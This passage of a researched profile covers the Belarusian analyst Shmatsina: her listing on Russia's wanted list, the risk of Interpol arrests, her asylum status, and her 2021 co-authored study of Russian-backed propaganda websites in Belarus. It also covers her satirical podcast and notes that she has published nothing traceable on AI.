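### The Russian wanted list and the risk of arrest abroad

After she heard about the Belarusian charges, Shmatsina discovered that she was also on a wanted list in Russia. She did not know why. In the essay she suggests that the reason could be the views on the war in Ukraine she had shared with the US Helsinki Commission, or a podcast on Russian politics she hosted with someone using the name Darth Putin KGB. She also told Cardinal News that it might be her work on Russian disinformation.

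A simpler explanation is that Shmatsina is probably in the Russian police database because of the case in Minsk, whatever Moscow thinks of her work. The database includes many Belarusians because Belarusian security agencies ask for them to be added, according to the Belarusian Association of Journalists' *Authorities place nearly 6,000 Belarusians on interstate wanted list*. *Merging Databases* (2024), by Belarus in Focus, reports that the news outlet Mediazona found 3,186 citizens and natives of Belarus in it in early February 2024. By 2026 there were nearly 6,000. The entries often do not state the offence. The Minsk case does not explain why only a few of the twenty were in the database, as she said in 2024. Minsk may have sent the names at different times, or Russia may have had its own reasons for adding her.

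Scholars at Risk warns that the convictions could lead to arrests through Interpol, which circulates requests between national police forces. Shmatsina doubted that Interpol would pursue the twenty, but when she lived in Europe she had been careful about travelling outside the EU. The case of Andrei Hnyot, an activist and journalist, suggests that her caution was sensible. Serbia detained him in October 2023 on an Interpol notice that Belarus had obtained on the basis of tax charges. Interpol withdrew the notice in July 2024 because it found the case political, but Serbia did not release him until the end of October. Countries on good terms with Minsk may be more dangerous. In November 2024 Vietnam handed Vasil Verameychyk, a former volunteer fighter for Ukraine, over to Belarus within a day of arresting him, according to human rights advocates cited by the State Department.

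In August 2024 the United States placed visa restrictions on 19 Belarusian officials and their associates, some for trying to misuse Interpol against dissidents, according to VOA's *A Multilateral Effort to Hold Lukashenka Regime Accountable*. None of the human rights groups that followed the analysts' case reports an Interpol notice against Shmatsina.

### Her studies and right to work

When Shmatsina published the essay, her application for asylum in the United States was still undecided, and she could not take a job because she had no work permit. The application had also interrupted her doctorate. She had been living on what she called "short visas here and there".

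The prosecution was probably not the only reason for the break from her studies. The break began around December 2023, about a month before the Investigative Committee announced its case, so she may not have known of the charges yet. She already had other reasons to seek asylum. Insiders had warned her that Belarusian embassies had blacklisted her and that border guards had orders to detain her. In September 2023 Lukashenka had also stopped embassies from renewing passports, so to get a new one she would have to return to Belarus, where she has since been sentenced to ten years in prison.

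## From digital rivalry to AI-enabled influence operations

### China's Digital Silk Road

The German Marshall Fund lists Shmatsina's 2020 project as "Digital Silk Road: Where Geopolitics Meets Cyber". The Digital Silk Road is the technological side of China's Belt and Road programme, through which Chinese companies build telecommunications networks, data centres and other digital infrastructure abroad. She planned to study the strategic interests behind it and what it could mean for Central and Eastern Europe.

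The German Marshall Fund normally publishes each fellow's policy paper, but there is no sign that Shmatsina's appeared. Her fellowship coincided with the election, the protests and her flight from Minsk, which may explain why, though neither she nor the fund seems to have said so. In 2023 the fund gave a fellowship to Arta Haxhixhemajli, from Kosovo, for a similar project on the Western Balkans, and she completed her paper.

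In a February 2021 interview with E-International Relations, Shmatsina recommended studying the Pentagon's war games over Taiwan and Michael O'Hanlon's book *The Senkaku Paradox*, on how conflicts over small places could escalate. She said it fascinated her that such rivalries were moving into the digital domain, and that whoever won the technological competition "will shape our century".

She did not say which technologies mattered most, who was ahead or how winning would lead to political power, and she did not mention AI or propaganda.

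### Russian disinformation in Belarus

Shmatsina also co-wrote a paper on Russian propaganda, *The Stalemate of Deepened Integration* (Navumau, Ilyina and Shmatsina, 2021), which examined 322 articles that ten Russian-backed websites published between September and December 2019. Her co-authors were Vasil Navumau, who studies protest movements and social media, and Anastasiya Ilyina, a former editor at European Radio for Belarus. The paper does not identify who did which part of the work, so its findings belong to all three.

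This is the only study of Russian disinformation that can be traced to Shmatsina, so it is the most likely example of the work that she told Cardinal News might have put her on Russia's wanted list. No other evidence links the paper to the listing.

Russia and Belarus agreed in 1999 to form a Union State but never carried out much of what they signed. In 2019 they were negotiating "deepened integration" while arguing about Russian oil taxes. Many people suspected that Moscow wanted Belarus to give up its sovereignty in return for economic benefits. Some analysts thought that Putin, who faced a term limit in 2024, planned to stay in power as head of a merged state. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this plan was only the analysts' speculation, since Putin had the Russian constitution amended instead.

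The authors relied on a 2019 study by EAST Center, a Warsaw think tank, to choose the websites. EAST Center had counted about 40 sites that spread false information about Belarus, around 15 of them aimed at particular regions.

The best evidence that Russians organised the sites comes from domain records. On 19 February 2018, one buyer bought the domain names for four regional sites, covering Vitsebsk, Mahiliou, Hrodna and Brest. EAST Center identified him as Aleksei Semenov, an employee of CIS-EMO, a Russian organisation that had sent observers to the 2014 referendum in Crimea. The sites had similar designs, and several displayed a regional coat of arms, which the authors think was meant to win readers' trust. Most of their content was ordinary news, and the propaganda appeared mainly in the blog and history sections.

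The case is weaker for some of the other sites. Mogilew.by dates from 2011, and the company that runs it does not disclose its owner. Politring, which presents itself as a discussion platform, also published independent experts and opposition politicians.

The authors sorted the 322 articles into four subjects.

| Subject | Articles | What the bloggers typically argued |
|---|---|---|
| The Belarusian opposition | 100 | Its leaders are corrupt radicals who want Western grants |
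| Integration with Russia | 96 | Closer union is natural, inevitable and good for Belarus |
| The 2019 parliamentary election | 64 | The vote was lawful, and the West had bribed observers who reported fraud |
| Ukraine, Poland and the West | 62 | Ukraine is destroying itself, and Poland acts for the United States |

The articles on integration promoted the "Russian World", the idea that Russian speakers in different countries belong to one community. The bloggers wanted it to replace both the Soviet-style patriotism that Lukashenka favours and the rival national identity based on the Belarusian language. Lev Krishtapovich, editor of the website Teleskop, wrote that Belarusian history was inseparable from Russian and Soviet history.

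The articles on the opposition were much cruder. When the politician Tatsiana Karatkevich visited NATO headquarters, one blogger wrote that North Korea would hang someone like her upside down. An anonymous article attacked a parliamentary candidate as a bad father and partner and included personal photographs from an unknown source. The bloggers also saw enemies inside the government. One predicted that pro-Western Catholics, including confidants of Foreign Minister Uladzimir Makei, would dominate the new parliament.

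Navumau and colleagues found that the sites rarely published outright fake news. The bloggers built their stories from distorted information, and the sites linked to one another, so readers kept seeing the same view. The authors say this was not information warfare, because the sites did not actively push an agenda on the public. But in their introduction they describe a "large-scale information attack" and posts designed to generate fake news. The more cautious description fits their examples better, since most are opinions, insults and slanted history.

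One of the most misleading claims the paper describes came from researchers at MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats, rather than from the websites. They reported that 90 per cent of Belarusians supported integration with Russia. To get this figure, they added the 57.6 per cent who wanted an alliance to the 31.8 per cent who preferred a partnership based on international agreements, which any two independent countries can have. Belarusian sociologists objected that the pollsters lacked the necessary accreditation and had worded the questions badly. One of them, Andrei Vardamatski, thought such polls were meant to make integration more popular.

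The study does not measure whether the articles changed anyone's mind. Three of the regional sites had only about 9,000 to 10,400 visitors a week, while Teleskop had between 40,000 and 70,000 a day. The authors also selected articles about particular political events, so their totals do not show what share of each site's output was propaganda. They write that Russian media had almost entirely shaped Belarusian opinion on the war in Ukraine, and one of their interviewees pointed in particular to television, which probably mattered more than these websites.

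The authors tested their findings in interviews with Belarusian experts. They give the number of interviewees as seven in one place and ten in another, and name seven. The experts agreed that Russian influence had been weak during the parliamentary campaign and stronger during the integration talks. Andrei Yahorau, a political scientist, thought Russia was not making full use of its outlets. Alena Artsiomenka, a sociologist, suspected that the outlets were preparing the ground for more serious interference later.

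### Advice to a government that did not want it

The experts recommended that the Belarusian government take the threat more seriously, produce better Belarusian news and act more firmly against Russian outlets. Several called for media literacy lessons from an early age. They also thought the government's 2019 information security policy was useless without practical steps to carry it out. Yury Shautsou, a political scientist, disagreed, saying that the authorities overestimated the danger from Russia and that any threat was more likely to come from the West.

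Yuras Hubarevich, an opposition politician, wanted the state to register independent media and let them sell advertising freely. He argued that these outlets already did the fact-checking that state television avoided, and that they could challenge Russian claims without drawing the government into a public quarrel with its ally. Vardamatski doubted that officials and civil society could work together, because officials cared more about spreading the government's view than about correcting false stories.

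Vardamatski turned out to be right. The interviews took place in the winter of 2019–2020, but the paper appeared in February 2021, after six months of mass arrests. By then there was little chance that the government would ask independent journalists and analysts for help.

Another weakness of the call for firmer action was that Belarus had already tried it. In December 2016 the authorities arrested three Belarusians who wrote for the Russian outlets Regnum, Lenta.ru and Eurasia Daily. The men spent over a year in jail before a court convicted them of inciting ethnic hatred and gave them suspended sentences. An earlier study quoted by EAST Center called the arrests the "most radical and inexpensive method" of fighting the campaign. Two years later, EAST Center found that the problem had become worse in both quantity and kind. The precedent also endangered critics of Russia. In 2024 the Minsk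 court convicted Shmatsina of a similar offence, assisting a group in inciting social hatred.

### The podcast with "Darth Putin"

In her 2021 interview, Shmatsina advised young scholars to build a personal brand. She warned that a brilliant researcher who only sits in the library could lose attention to someone who posts quicker, shallower analysis on social media. Her podcast, *In the bunker with Darth Putin*, which she co-hosts with a satirist who plays the Russian president, fits this advice. According to the programme's description, they record in a bunker over a dial-up modem, and listeners may hear Dmitry Medvedev, Putin's former stand-in as president, snoring drunkenly on the sofa.

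The podcast was running by June 2024, when she mentioned it in her Lawfare essay. Podm8, a podcast directory, lists 35 episodes up to 4 June 2025. Most of the recent ones are interviews about Russia, the war in Ukraine and European security. Guests have included Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, Ben Hodges, a retired American general, and John Sipher, a former CIA officer. In September 2024 Shmatsina and Darth discussed Belarusian lawyers in an episode without a guest. She had described the lawyers' lack of independence in the Lawfare essay.

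The podcast mixes satire with serious conversation. When Benjamin Wittes of Lawfare came on to discuss Donald Trump's trials and the 2024 election, Darth plotted to return Trump to the White House. In an episode with the Danish military analyst Anders Puck Nielsen, Darth complained that the other two were stealing his podcast. Puck Nielsen then switched roles with Shmatsina and questioned her about Belarus.

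At least two episodes deal with influence operations or the platforms they use. In "Russia is now afraid of using Telegram", Shmatsina hosted Eto Buziashvili, who researches Russian disinformation. It is dated 31 August 2024, a week after French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov. On 4 June 2025 her guest was Liubov Tsybulska, a Ukrainian specialist in countering Russian propaganda, who discussed Russian culture as a tool of propaganda and soft power. The 2019 study covered a similar subject, describing bloggers who offered Russian culture as a replacement for a supposedly weak Belarusian one. Shmatsina does not necessarily share her guests' arguments.

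### Artificial intelligence

Shmatsina has no traceable article, talk or interview about AI, including in 2025 and 2026. Neither Lawfare nor the Renew Democracy Initiative lists AI among her subjects, though the Initiative does list foreign influence. None of the twenty most recent podcast titles on Podm8 refers to AI. She may have discussed AI in an unpublished talk or in one of her articles in another language, but there is no basis for attributing a view on it to her.

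Her study of disinformation covers bloggers who were writing three years before ChatGPT was released. Her other subject is the Digital Silk Road, which China increasingly uses to work with countries in the Global South on AI as well as digital infrastructure, according to DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026). A study of the programme today would probably have to cover AI cooperation, but the outline of Shmatsina's 2020 project did not mention it.
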